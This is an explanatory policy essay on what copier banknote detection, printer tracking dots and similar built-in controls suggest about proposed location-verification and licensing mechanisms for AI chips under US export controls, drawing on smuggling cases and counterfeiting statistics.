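# What Banknote-Detecting Copiers, Printer Tracking Dots and DRM Teach About Built-in Controls on AI Chips

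## Built-in controls and why they are proposed for AI chips

A built-in control is a feature that a manufacturer puts in a device to restrict or report on its use after the sale. For example, many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number. Governments and researchers now propose similar controls for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Such a chip might report its location, or stop working if it isn't authorised. Copiers and chips raise the same practical question of whether a seller or a state can keep control of a machine that someone else owns. The new owner has unlimited private access to the machine and may badly want to remove the control.

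### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that AI systems need in enormous quantities. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. The parts of a processor that do the calculating are called cores. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, a typical central processor has between 8 and 16 cores, which work through complex tasks in sequence, while a GPU has thousands of small ones that all work on simple operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them.

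Developers need AI chips in bulk because, over the past decade, AI models have gained abilities largely through being trained with more computation. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows more than fourfold a year. They say leading developers typically use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train such a system. The H100 has become a unit for measuring data centre capacity. The largest data centre of mid-2024 had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for the largest site of 2026.

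Chips appeal to regulators because AI needs so much hardware. A chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it round the world. The relevant chips are also rare. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were fewer than three in every million chips made, so a rule aimed at them need not affect the chips in washing machines or cars.

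An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the main American statute covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled goods and administers the licences. In October 2022 it extended the controls to advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the change on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice.

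BIS has since eased some of these terms and tightened others. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed in November. Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, although qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt. They also need a licence, anywhere in the world, for chips they know will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Checking a chip's location would not prevent this kind of remote use, because a Chinese firm can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

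### After the sale

All of these controls rely on paperwork, most of it completed before the chip is shipped. For example, under the H200 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter certifies that American customers will not face shortages and that the Chinese buyer will screen its own users, and an independent laboratory tests a sample of the chips in the United States. That test can confirm what the chip is, but not what happens to it a year later. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications, but according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, as of July 2026 the agency was struggling to carry out even its existing checks with a small budget and outdated technology.

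AI chips are hard to trace once they are resold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, an official roster of barred organisations. For a few thousand dollars, a smuggler can set up a new, unlisted company in hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it. Inspection did not prevent smuggling in one reported case, in which a smuggler formed a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for the inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists what appears to be the same deal at $120 million, and notes that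 an order of that size triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia's own staff.

Other chips travel in smaller lots. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months as part of larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

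Officials cannot tell harmless users from harmful ones once chips have shipped, so they write rules for whole countries and whole classes of chip, which also affect honest buyers. CNAS argues that this approach burdens American firms and encourages foreign firms to design products that don't rely on American suppliers. On this view, rules could be narrower if chips could provide information about how they are used.

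### Blocking, tracing and locking

Built-in controls come in three kinds: blocking, tracing and locking. Blocking prevents one particular act and leaves the rest of the machine alone, as when a copier will not reproduce banknotes but will copy any other sheet of paper. Tracing leaves or sends evidence of use without preventing it, as a printer's yellow dots do. Locking allows the device to run only what somebody has authorised. For example, the iPhone's hardware prevents the owner from installing unauthorised applications.

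Blocking, locking and tracing controls fail in different ways. A blocking control lets through anything forbidden that it fails to recognise. A lock tends to fail by stopping legitimate users from running something harmless. Tracing fails unless someone reads the evidence and acts on it. Avellar makes this point about the export checks now on offer, which can detect a violation but cannot enforce anything by themselves.

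Firmware is software stored in a device that runs its basic functions, starting when the power comes on. The maker can often update it, and so can often add, repair or remove a control after the sale. A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets a device decrypt data or prove its identity. A manufacturer can also use a key of its own to put a digital signature on its firmware, which the device can check before running the code.

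Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it is running, which a remote party can check. Commonly, the remote party sends the device a new random number. The device combines that number with a report on its own state, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back. The remote party then checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the random number is new each time, a recorded answer from an earlier exchange will fail the check. The exchange can be trusted only if the key stays secret and the component that writes the report records the device's state correctly.

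CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) mentions two uses of attestation, both already routine. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a security component in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The technology is similar, but Google owns its chips and wants the check to be sound, while a cheating player owns the computer and wants the check to fail.

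The policy literature calls built-in controls on AI chips "hardware-enabled mechanisms". CNAS describes three. In the first, a chip answers timed signals from known servers to show roughly how far away it can be. The second caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed, to prevent the training of the largest models. The third is a licence that runs out as the chip works, after which the chip slows down or stops. The first is tracing, the second blocking and the third locking. Tracing has come closest to law, through the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the bill aims to prevent illegal diversion of American chips, above all to China.

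People on both sides of the debate already argue from history. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics compare location verification to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for access to encrypted communications, and that advocates respond by comparing it to the iPhone. Both comparisons are fair within limits. But one well-chosen precedent can support almost any conclusion about built-in controls, which is a reason to examine more of them using the same questions.

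### Questions for comparing cases

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to get round a mechanism. CNAS notes that this may be a company avoiding a regulation rather than an enemy in any wider sense. It also concedes that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to resist a well-funded attacker with the hardware in hand. The cost of defeating a control matters relative to the value of doing so. In one reported case in Epoch AI's records, about 2,000 smuggled chips with a manufacturer's price of around $50 million resold for $103 million, a margin of roughly $26,000 a chip before the smuggler's expenses. A control that cost $500 per device to defeat would be enough to protect a home printer, but it would barely reduce that margin.

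Two controls that are equally hard to break the first time can remain effective for very different lengths of time, depending on whether defeating the control on one device defeats it on all of them. If every unit depends on the same secret, one skilled person can do the work once and everyone else can download the result. If each unit has its own key and someone must work on each by hand, the work starts again with every device.

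Buyers can circumvent a built-in control by breaking it or by choosing a device without one, so it matters how many makers must cooperate. AI chips look promising in this respect. CNAS observes that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to coordinate. But China also makes its own AI chips, which an American mandate would not cover.

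Built-in controls do not always benefit the device's owner. The iPhone's security module helps to deter theft, so the phone's user has a reason to want it. A copier's owner gets little from the machine's refusal to copy money, which mainly benefits the central bank and everyone who uses cash. Advocates of controls on AI chips propose a trade with chipmakers, in which verifiable chips would avoid wider export bans. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before they rolled back any existing ban, and would probably want other defences anyway.

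Keeping a control secret can leave adversaries unaware of it for a time, but it prevents outside experts from looking for flaws or abuses. It also means that buyers never agreed to the control, and they may resent that when they find out.

After sale, the maker can fix a mistake in a control's firmware with an update, but a mistake in the silicon generally stays until the owner scraps the machine. The design CNAS sketches would block a chip from operating without current firmware, so that owners could not decline a repair. It would also let a manufacturer, or a government with influence over one, change the terms on which a customer's chips run long after the customer has paid for them.

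How anyone would know that a control worked is probably the hardest of the seven questions to answer. There is no record of the forgers who gave up or the smugglers who succeeded. Epoch AI put the share of chip diversion that comes to light at between 10% and 80%, and that uncertainty accounts for much of the spread in its estimate of diversion. The answer also depends on what "worked" means. Avellar argues that a mechanism can be valuable without being impossible to evade, provided it makes evasion more expensive. By that standard, a control that someone has defeated may still be a success, so the number of known defeats is a poor measure of whether it worked.

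### The limits of historical cases

Few built-in controls have a well-documented history, and those that do are not a random sample. Several became famous because someone defeated them in public. Journalists don't cover the controls that nobody bothered to attack, or those that someone defeated quietly for profit. Leaving out the first group makes built-in controls look worse than they are, and leaving out the second makes them look better, but no one knows the size of either effect. The failure rate among half a dozen cases therefore shouldn't be treated as the odds for AI chips. The adversaries also differ too much, since someone trying to watch a film on an unauthorized computer has far fewer resources than a procurement network with $120 million to spend.

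Cases can still settle some questions. If a control held for years against the people it was meant to stop, then a lasting control is possible, even if in theory it should have failed. And when controls in unrelated industries fail for the same identifiable reason, a designer who ignores that reason should be able to explain why the next device will be different.

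## Copiers and image software that refuse to reproduce banknotes

Many colour copiers, scanners, printers and image-editing programs check for banknotes and refuse to reproduce them. Central banks arranged this blocking control with manufacturers, even though no law required it. It uses two separate techniques, which press reports have sometimes confused. Colour copiers detect a pattern of five small circles printed on the note. Image-editing software detects a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the note's design that a program can detect but a person would not notice.

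### Why central banks went to the equipment makers

Traditionally, a banknote's best protection was that few people could print one. Issuers used engraved plates and high-pressure presses to produce fine lines and shading that other processes could only approximate. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, describes how colour copiers and printers eroded that advantage. American currency authorities had sponsored studies of the problem since 1983, and all concluded that good colour machines at falling prices posed a very serious threat. In 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, for more than $40,000 each. By 1993 one model cost $13,500, and anyone with a personal computer could add a reasonable scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic colour printer for $1,000 or less. The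 committee thought printers more dangerous than copiers because they were cheaper and already part of home computer systems.

The committee distinguished professional counterfeiters from petty criminals with limited resources and from opportunists who were not otherwise criminals. Professionals made most counterfeit notes at the time, using lithographic presses, which a control in an office copier would not affect. The committee's new worry was opportunists. Most of the early inkjet printer cases involved only a few notes each, and the committee attributed them to casual counterfeiters.

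Someone who copies a $20 note on impulse has little money at stake and no special skill, and may well give up when the machine won't copy it. Such a person is much easier to stop than the chip smugglers described earlier, who could make about $26,000 on each chip. There were also few manufacturers to persuade. The National Research Council counted 21 companies making colour copiers and printers in 1992.

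In the early 1990s the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) countries formed Special Study Group 2 to examine the threat. It later became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which still runs the programme.

### The five circles

In 1994 Omron, a Japanese electronics company, applied for a patent on a way for copiers, scanners and printers to identify an image. Judging by the application, Omron designed both the five-circle pattern and the method of detecting it, but the inventors and the banks that use the pattern have kept the technical details secret. Issuers began printing the circles on banknotes in about 1996. Germany was among the first, with its 50, 100 and 200 mark notes.

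The public learned of the pattern six years later. Markus Kuhn, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, noticed the circles on the new ten-euro note while experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that refused to copy banknotes. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a single slide dated 8 February 2002, describes five circles, each 1 millimetre across, usually yellow but often green or orange. The copier searches the scanned page for such circles and refuses to copy the page if they lie in the right arrangement. Kuhn's name for the pattern combines EUR, the currency code for the euro, with Orion, the constellation it resembles.

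Designers often work the circles into the picture. On an older £20 note with a portrait of the composer Edward Elgar, they are the heads of musical notes. On some dollar bills they are the zeros in small yellow numbers, and on Japanese notes they sometimes appear as flowers.

Steven Murdoch, who worked in the same Cambridge laboratory as Kuhn, ran tests on banknote detection. His *Software Detection of Currency* reports that the pattern of five circles alone determined whether the copier in question would duplicate an item. The machine will therefore refuse any sheet with the circles on it, whether or not it is money. Central banks wanted copiers to protect currency, but anyone who can print the circles can use them to protect another document. Other organisations have done this with cheques and property deeds. In December 2025, for example, victims of a data breach at an American health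 insurer received settlement cheques with several copies of the pattern on them.

A copier can recognise only notes that carry the pattern, so even with the copier makers' cooperation, the control spread only as fast as countries redesigned their currency. The Bank of England put the circles on its £20 note from 1999 and its £10 note from 2000. All euro notes had them from the start in 2002. The United States added them to the $20 and $50 notes in the 2004 series, but did not add them to the $100 note, its most valuable in circulation, until the 2009 series.

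Central banks kept using the pattern after Kuhn discovered it. Japan put it on the notes it issued in 2024, and it is also on the Caribbean guilder, a new currency introduced in 2025. Publicity probably did little harm because knowing about the circles does not remove them from a note or disable the copier's check. Central banks presumably think the pattern helps, but five extra circles cost so little to print that their continued use is only weak evidence that they stop many people.

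The pattern has also spread well beyond the CBCDG's member central banks. China and India are not members, yet the yuan and the rupee carry a variant in which the circles form a pentagon. Nearly every government wants to protect its currency from copying, so a manufacturer that sells copiers worldwide can build in the check without offending any of them. American controls on AI chips don't have this advantage, because their main purpose is to keep chips away from a country that wants them.

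### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

The check in copiers didn't cover scanners and printers attached to home computers, which the American committee had considered the greater danger. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting by personal computer, and in March 2004 they took note of the result. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution that serves central banks and houses the CBCDG's secretariat, made the system public in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The announcement described the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) as a set of technologies that stop home computers and imaging equipment from scanning or copying protected notes. The CBCDG then had 27 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities.

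The technology appears to come from Digimarc, an American company that specialises in digital watermarks. In November 1999, while preparing to go public, Digimarc filed a contract titled "Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement" with the American securities regulator. The filing came six months before the governors' formal mandate, so some development must already have been under way.

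The image software came to public attention two years after Kuhn's slide, and people at first assumed that it looked for the same five circles. Murdoch tested the software with large numbers of images and found that it did not rely on the circles. Outsiders have identified the real signal as a Digimarc watermark, but little else about the system is publicly known. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) still described how it works as not publicly known.

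In June 2004 The Observer, a British Sunday paper, wrongly reported that the new software detected the five circles rather than the watermark. EDRi (2004), a European digital rights organisation, repeated the mistake in its newsletter that August. The mistake matters because the two controls have different histories. Anyone can see the circles once they know where to look, whereas the watermark is invisible and its designers have never explained it. A report that one check had failed would therefore not show whether the other still worked.

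### How manufacturers came to adopt it

In January 2004, GCN, an American trade publication for government technology staff, reported that the central banks' group had made the code available to the digital-imaging industry free of charge. Susan Stawick, a spokeswoman for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, told GCN that the Fed had approached the industry for help. Because of confidentiality agreements, she would not say how many companies had accepted. The Fed had budgeted $2.9 million for research on counterfeit deterrence in the 2003 financial year, a small sum for a programme meant to reach most of the world's image software.

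Companies received the code as a sealed module, finished software that they could build into a product but could not read. Murdoch (2004), in a talk also titled *Software Detection of Currency*, named Adobe's Photoshop, Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers (the software that lets a computer control a printer) and Canon's scanner software among the products that contained it. Murdoch added that even the programs' developers did not know the details of the detection method.

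Because the module was sealed, companies that used it never learned how it detected banknotes and so could not leak the method. This also meant they could not fully explain how their own products worked. If Photoshop mistook an ordinary picture for a banknote, Adobe's engineers could report the fault but could not look inside the module to find the cause.

Estimates of how widely the CDS had been adopted by 2004 are rough. *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures* (Harkless, 2004), a message to a computer security mailing list, summarised an Associated Press story that put adoption at about 90% of printer drivers, with scanner firmware to follow. The Bank for International Settlements mentioned only "several leading" hardware and software manufacturers. Nobody outside the group could check either description because the contracts were confidential.

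Companies had little reason to refuse the CDS. The code was free, and Adobe said it slowed its software by a fraction of a second. Few customers needed to edit pictures of money, and no manufacturer would want its products to be known as good tools for counterfeiting. Competitors were adopting the system too. Chipmakers would have more reason to refuse a control on AI chips if it lost them sales to buyers who could get similar hardware elsewhere.

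### The Photoshop dispute

Adobe released Photoshop CS, the first version to contain the system, in October 2003. According to GCN, the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it, so customers found out when the program refused to open their images of banknotes. By January 2004 the story was in the national press.

The central banks had planned for customers to discover the system, but had decided not to tell them about it first. In an internal email dated 8 January 2004, Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official, wrote that Adobe's project manager had passed on customers' comments and questions, and that people on the web were also discussing printers and another image editor, PhotoImpact. "The situation is unfolding much as we anticipated," she wrote. Adobe had sent the central banks a draft of its public statement, which Foster thought was fine with a few minor edits and consistent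 with the group's communications policy. She also said that the group would add an explanation of the CDS to its own website.

Adobe defended the decision, telling CBS News that adopting the technology was "not a step down the road towards Adobe becoming Big Brother". It asked customers to report unexpected glitches and admitted that such a new technology might have room for improvement. Adobe's spokesman Russell Brady told GCN that other software companies had adopted the system earlier, and that Adobe would explain the feature on its website because of the publicity.

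Some customers objected on principle. One argued, in CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, that the government should deal with counterfeiting itself and not put its powers into a commercial product. This objection applies however well the detection works, because Photoshop's buyers had paid Adobe for a tool and Adobe had let a third party decide one thing it would not do.

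Others objected on practical grounds, because copying a banknote is often legal. Artists and designers use pictures of money in advertisements and illustrations, within limits each country sets, such as on size. Fred Reed edited *Paper Money*, the journal of a collectors' society, and wrote books and articles about currency. In *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004), an item in The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin and banknote collectors, he said the change "could really cramp what I do". He conceded that governments and large companies would not give his worries much weight.

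Reed was right that the software made no allowance for people like him. The module can detect a banknote, but it can't distinguish a forger from the editor of a collectors' journal. The law on reproducing money depends on the copy's size and purpose, which the module can't determine from the note's watermark, so the software applied a stricter rule than the law did. A blocking control can fail by blocking permitted uses as well as by missing forbidden ones. Any AI chip that had to separate forbidden computations from permitted ones that looked much the same would have a similar problem.

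Central banks responded by supplying pictures themselves. The Bank for International Settlements promised that, wherever the technology restricted copying, the central bank or another authority would make banknote images available for reproduction under its own rules. A website, rulesforuse.org, directs people to each country's regulations and to the images. Publishers could still reproduce banknotes, but they now had to get the picture from the issuer instead of copying a note themselves and being answerable if they broke the law.

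By mid-January 2004, press reports were describing the software check as easy to avoid. Neither Adobe nor the central banks withdrew it, which is consistent with a control aimed at people who act on impulse. But it inconvenienced lawful users whether or not it hindered any forger.

### The European plan to make detection compulsory

The voluntary approach left out any company that chose not to take part. European officials considered closing this gap by law, and CBS News mentioned a formal European proposal in its January 2004 coverage of the Photoshop dispute. The same year, Gerhard Schmid, a member of the European Parliament, submitted a written question to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. In *Standard di sicurezza in materia di trattamento delle immagini* (Schmid, 2004), he called the mechanism an important means of preventing counterfeiting and asked whether the Commission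 knew of it and whether it intended to make it a compulsory security standard.

The European Central Bank (ECB) publicly supported the idea. In August 2004 the ECB's *Euro banknotes* (2004) announced a public consultation on EU-wide legislation that would require manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the CBCDG's modules in their products. The ECB based its involvement on its power to issue banknotes, which it read as including a right to take all necessary measures against counterfeiting. The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* reported the plan the same month. The Observer had reported in June that officials would draft the legislation by the end of the year.

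Open-source software was the obvious difficulty, because anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The usual example was GIMP, a free image editor comparable to Photoshop. The day after The Observer's story appeared, the American journalist Declan McCullagh argued in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (2004) that the plan depended on users being unable to modify their own software and on suppliers being subject to European law. Neither assumption tends to hold for open-source programs. As far as McCullagh could tell, some students in Berkeley, California, coordinated GIMP's development, and they might not care what a European government demanded.

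On another mailing list, Horns (2004), in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, asked whether GIMP would be banned. The question was reasonable because the CDS came as a sealed module with a confidentiality agreement, while GIMP's licence requires anyone who distributes the program to make its source code available. If the law had required the check, the central banks would have had to publish their detection method, or lawmakers would have had to exempt open-source programs or ban them. Publishing the method would have given up the secrecy that the system partly relied on. An exemption would have left a capable free editor without the check, and a ban would have made software used by many harmless people illegal in order to stop a few forgers.

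Hardware would have been much easier to regulate, because a scanner has a manufacturer and usually an importer, and officials can stop it at a border. A program that volunteers write and users download may have no manufacturer or importer. In this respect AI chips are more like scanners than like GIMP.

The plan seems to have lapsed without any announcement. The ECB's *Annual Report 2004* (2005) omits it from its account of counterfeit deterrence work. That account does mention the International Counterfeit Deterrence Centre at the ECB, which evaluated new reproduction equipment and deterrence systems and supported the CBCDG. In August 2005, the ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) set out a research strategy of making notes "self-defending", so that they would not have to rely on heavy law enforcement. The ECB presented this as the traditional European approach, so the strategy does not reject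 the mandate, but it again relies on the banknote itself to resist counterfeiting.

Other governments also considered compulsion. The CBCDG's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* page mentions countries that are considering legislation, import restrictions and a preference for equipment containing the CDS in government purchasing, but it still describes adoption by manufacturers as voluntary. If most of the industry adopted the system voluntarily, the lack of a mandate may have made little difference to the big brands. A mandate would have mattered most for the small suppliers and volunteer projects that were hardest to reach by law.

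### The central banks' defence of the system

The CBCDG argues that the CDS protects ordinary people. Nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a counterfeit note, so the loss, though small for society as a whole, falls entirely on whoever is holding the note when someone notices it is fake. Counterfeits can also make people unsure about accepting cash.

The CBCDG says that the CDS does not track the use of a computer or an imaging tool, and that independent third-party testing has confirmed that the system does not affect individual privacy in any way. It does not identify the testers or say what they examined, which weakens the evidence. Still, the claim is plausible because the CDS only has to refuse an image, which it can do inside the machine without revealing information to anyone, unlike a printer that marks its pages.

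The group also argues that the CDS is one of several layers of protection. A forger who manages to print a banknote image still has to find convincing paper, imitate features such as raised print, and pass the note to someone who may inspect it. In 2005, the ECB named three main ways to guard against counterfeits: security features on the notes, public education about those features, and good police work. It didn't include controls in copiers or software.

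An imperfect control on copiers is easier to justify because other checks back it up. If the copier fails to recognise a note, a cashier may still reject the copy, and the police may trace it. A smuggled AI chip faces no such second check, because it works as well for the smuggler's customer as for anyone else. A control on the chip would need to be harder to defeat or be backed by other measures, such as inspections and investigations of resellers.

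### The system today

The CBCDG has grown slowly. It had 27 members in 2004, 32 by the time of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and 35 by 2022. It now lists 36 central banks and note-printing authorities from 35 countries. There is one more member than there are countries because both the ECB and the euro area's national central banks belong. Croatia, Latvia, Lithuania and South Africa are on the current list but not on the earlier list of 32.

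Digimarc remains the supplier. In December 2022, two years before its agreement with the group was due to expire, Digimarc (2022) announced a five-year extension to the end of 2029. In the same announcement Erick Lacourrège, who chaired the group's executive committee, called Digimarc a major contributor to the programme's success. A customer's praise in a supplier's press release is weak evidence, but central banks that had lost faith in the watermark would have had little reason to renew early.

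The ECB still counts the system among its defences. *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), published in November, concerns an EU programme that funds training and cooperation against counterfeiting. It says that counterfeiters rely on many kinds of digital imaging equipment and programs, and that the CBCDG responds by supporting systems that stop people from scanning or copying protected notes. The Bank for International Settlements described the CDS in almost the same way in 2004. The opinion gives no figure for how many copies the system has prevented, and it does not ask for a law requiring manufacturers to include the system.

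## What happened to counterfeiting after copiers began to block banknotes

Counterfeiters of American money use home and office equipment far more than they did before copiers and image software began to block banknotes. Yet counterfeits of all kinds have become rarer relative to genuine notes. Neither trend shows whether blocking worked, because much else changed over the same years and nobody counted the copies that machines refused to make.

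Central banks have historically kept their counterfeiting statistics secret, according to Currency News' *The Secret World of Fake Cash*. Detailed American figures exist partly because a 1996 law required the Treasury to report to Congress on the use and counterfeiting of dollars abroad.

### The growth of digital counterfeiting

American officials call a counterfeit "digital" if it was made on a copier or computer printer rather than a printing press. The digital share of counterfeits detected in the United States rose from under 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002, according to *Counterfeit Deterrence*, a fact sheet from the Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury.

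By fiscal 2005, which ended that September, the share was over half. The published figures differ slightly because they count different things. A later fact sheet with the same title, the Federal Reserve, U.S. Treasury and U.S. Secret Service's *Counterfeit Deterrence*, gives 52%, which matches the share of ink-jet notes among counterfeits that were "passed", or spent. Adding passed notes from copiers and laser printers raises it to 56%. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) gives 54%, which fits the same data if the count also includes notes seized before anyone could spend them. In fiscal 2013, nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeits recovered in the United States came from ink-jet or laser printers, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money*.

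Most of this growth came too early for blocking to have had much effect on it. According to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), digitally produced notes rose from 3% of passed counterfeits in fiscal 1996 to 43% in fiscal 1998, then stayed between 36% and 47% until 2003. During those years American notes did not carry the five circles that copiers look for, though some machines may have recognised the older designs in other ways. The first American note with the circles was a new $20 note, which came out in October 2003, the same month as the first version of Photoshop with a banknote check.

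The value of digital counterfeits passed in the United States rose from $15.7 million in fiscal 2003 to $29.2 million in fiscal 2005. This seems to count against blocking, but a new control takes time to spread. People keep their old printers and software for years, and the United States does not recall old notes, so much of the currency in use had no circles for a long time. Equipment was also getting cheaper. By 2006, the U.S. Treasury estimated that a digital counterfeiter could buy everything needed for under $300, far less than in 1993, so the increase might have been larger without blocking.

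Blocking did not stop every counterfeiter. Nextgov describes a woman who pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake $50 and $100 notes over two years with a Hewlett-Packard printer. HP had adopted the central banks' module, and although her printer may not have had it, HP's participation did not prevent the crime.

### Five classes of counterfeiter

The National Research Council committee divided counterfeiters into five classes according to their skills and equipment:

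- Primitive counterfeiters alter notes by hand, for example by pasting the numbers from a higher denomination onto a $10 note.
- Hobbyists are typically young adults, with a median age of perhaps 18, who print a few notes at a time on equipment they already have.
- Petty criminals use similar equipment but counterfeit repeatedly, and may buy better paper and inks.
- Professional criminals print large quantities, usually on offset presses, and distribute them through criminal networks.
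- State-sponsored counterfeiters have a government's resources and can make their own paper and inks.

*A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), the second report by the National Research Council's committee, calls the hobbyists "opportunists", which is probably a better name for people who may counterfeit notes only once or twice.

A table in the 2006 report uses Secret Service data to link these classes to the counterfeits found in fiscal 2005. The figures below cover notes passed in the United States and omit primitive counterfeiters because they produce so little.

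| Printing method | Main class of counterfeiter | Value passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printer | Hobbyists and petty criminals | $29.2 million | 52% |
| Copier or laser printer | Hobbyists and petty criminals | $2.2 million | 4% |
| Offset press in the United States | Professionals | $2.3 million | 4% |
| Offset press abroad | Professionals | $21.2 million | 38% |
| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored | $1.4 million | 2% |
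| All methods | | $56.2 million | 100% |

Hobbyists and petty criminals therefore accounted for 56% of the value passed. The other 44% came from printing presses, which blocking cannot stop. The clearest example is the state-sponsored "supernotes", which the U.S. Treasury attributes to North Korea. Their makers don't need a photocopier because they use intaglio, the engraved, high-pressure process that the American government uses for its own notes.

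Blocking doesn't affect primitive counterfeiters either, since they don't use digital equipment. That leaves hobbyists, petty criminals and perhaps a few professionals who use high-end ink-jet printers. The committee thought that blocking "undoubtedly" deterred casual counterfeiters but would not stop a determined hacker. In 2007 it rated how useful each security feature was against each class of counterfeiter, and judged the digital watermark significantly useful against only one of the five classes. Given the committee's other remarks, that class must be the opportunists. The committee based these ratings on reasoning about what each class could do, not on measurements.

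Although their range was narrow, blocking controls were aimed at a large group. In fiscal 2005 the Secret Service shut down 611 counterfeiting operations in the United States, of which 598 used digital equipment. Ten years earlier the figures were 153 and 29. Over five years, about one operation in five involved juveniles. Many of these people had probably never considered buying a printing press, so a printer that blocked banknotes might well have ended the attempt. But everyone in these figures managed to print something, so blocking did not stop them.

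The figures for copiers are more encouraging. In 1993 the National Research Council reported that the value of counterfeits from office copiers had grown from $1 million in 1990 to between $6 million and $8 million in 1992, when the United States had about 30,000 colour copiers. In fiscal 2005, copiers and laser printers together produced $2.9 million in notes passed or seized in the country. The two sets of figures may not cover the same categories, but if they are comparable, copier counterfeiting fell by more than half while colour copiers became much more common. The check in copiers could explain the fall, but so could counterfeiters moving to ink-jet printers, which were cheaper and which they could use in private. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that blocking worked.

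### How rare counterfeits are now

Judson (2025), a Federal Reserve economist, estimated the value of counterfeit notes circulating in the United States at any one time in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*. Federal Reserve machines check the notes that commercial banks deposit, and in fiscal 2023 they found 7.6 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes. Judson multiplied this rate by the value of $100 notes in the country, which is uncertain because so many are abroad. If between 40% and 80% are abroad, the result is between $2.8 million and $8.5 million in fake $100 notes. Smaller denominations add about $1 million.

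This is a minimum, because shops and commercial banks remove many counterfeits before they get as far as the Federal Reserve. The second set of data helps to correct for this. The Secret Service collects the counterfeits that anyone finds in the United States, and receives about thirty times as many as the Federal Reserve does. In fiscal 2023 they came to $102 million. But that is a total for the whole year, and most of those notes were not in circulation at the same time. Converting it into the amount circulating at one moment requires an estimate of how long a counterfeit lasts:

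value in circulation = value passed per year × average lifespan in years

If a typical counterfeit lasts a month, $102 million a year means about $8.5 million is in circulation at once, which is close to the minimum from the Federal Reserve's data. If it lasts three months, the figure is about $25 million. Secret Service investigators find that counterfeits rarely survive more than a couple of transactions, so Judson considers a lifespan of about a month more realistic. The paper's most likely estimate is $15 million, or one counterfeit for every 80,000 genuine notes. Its upper limit is $30 million, or one for every 40,000.

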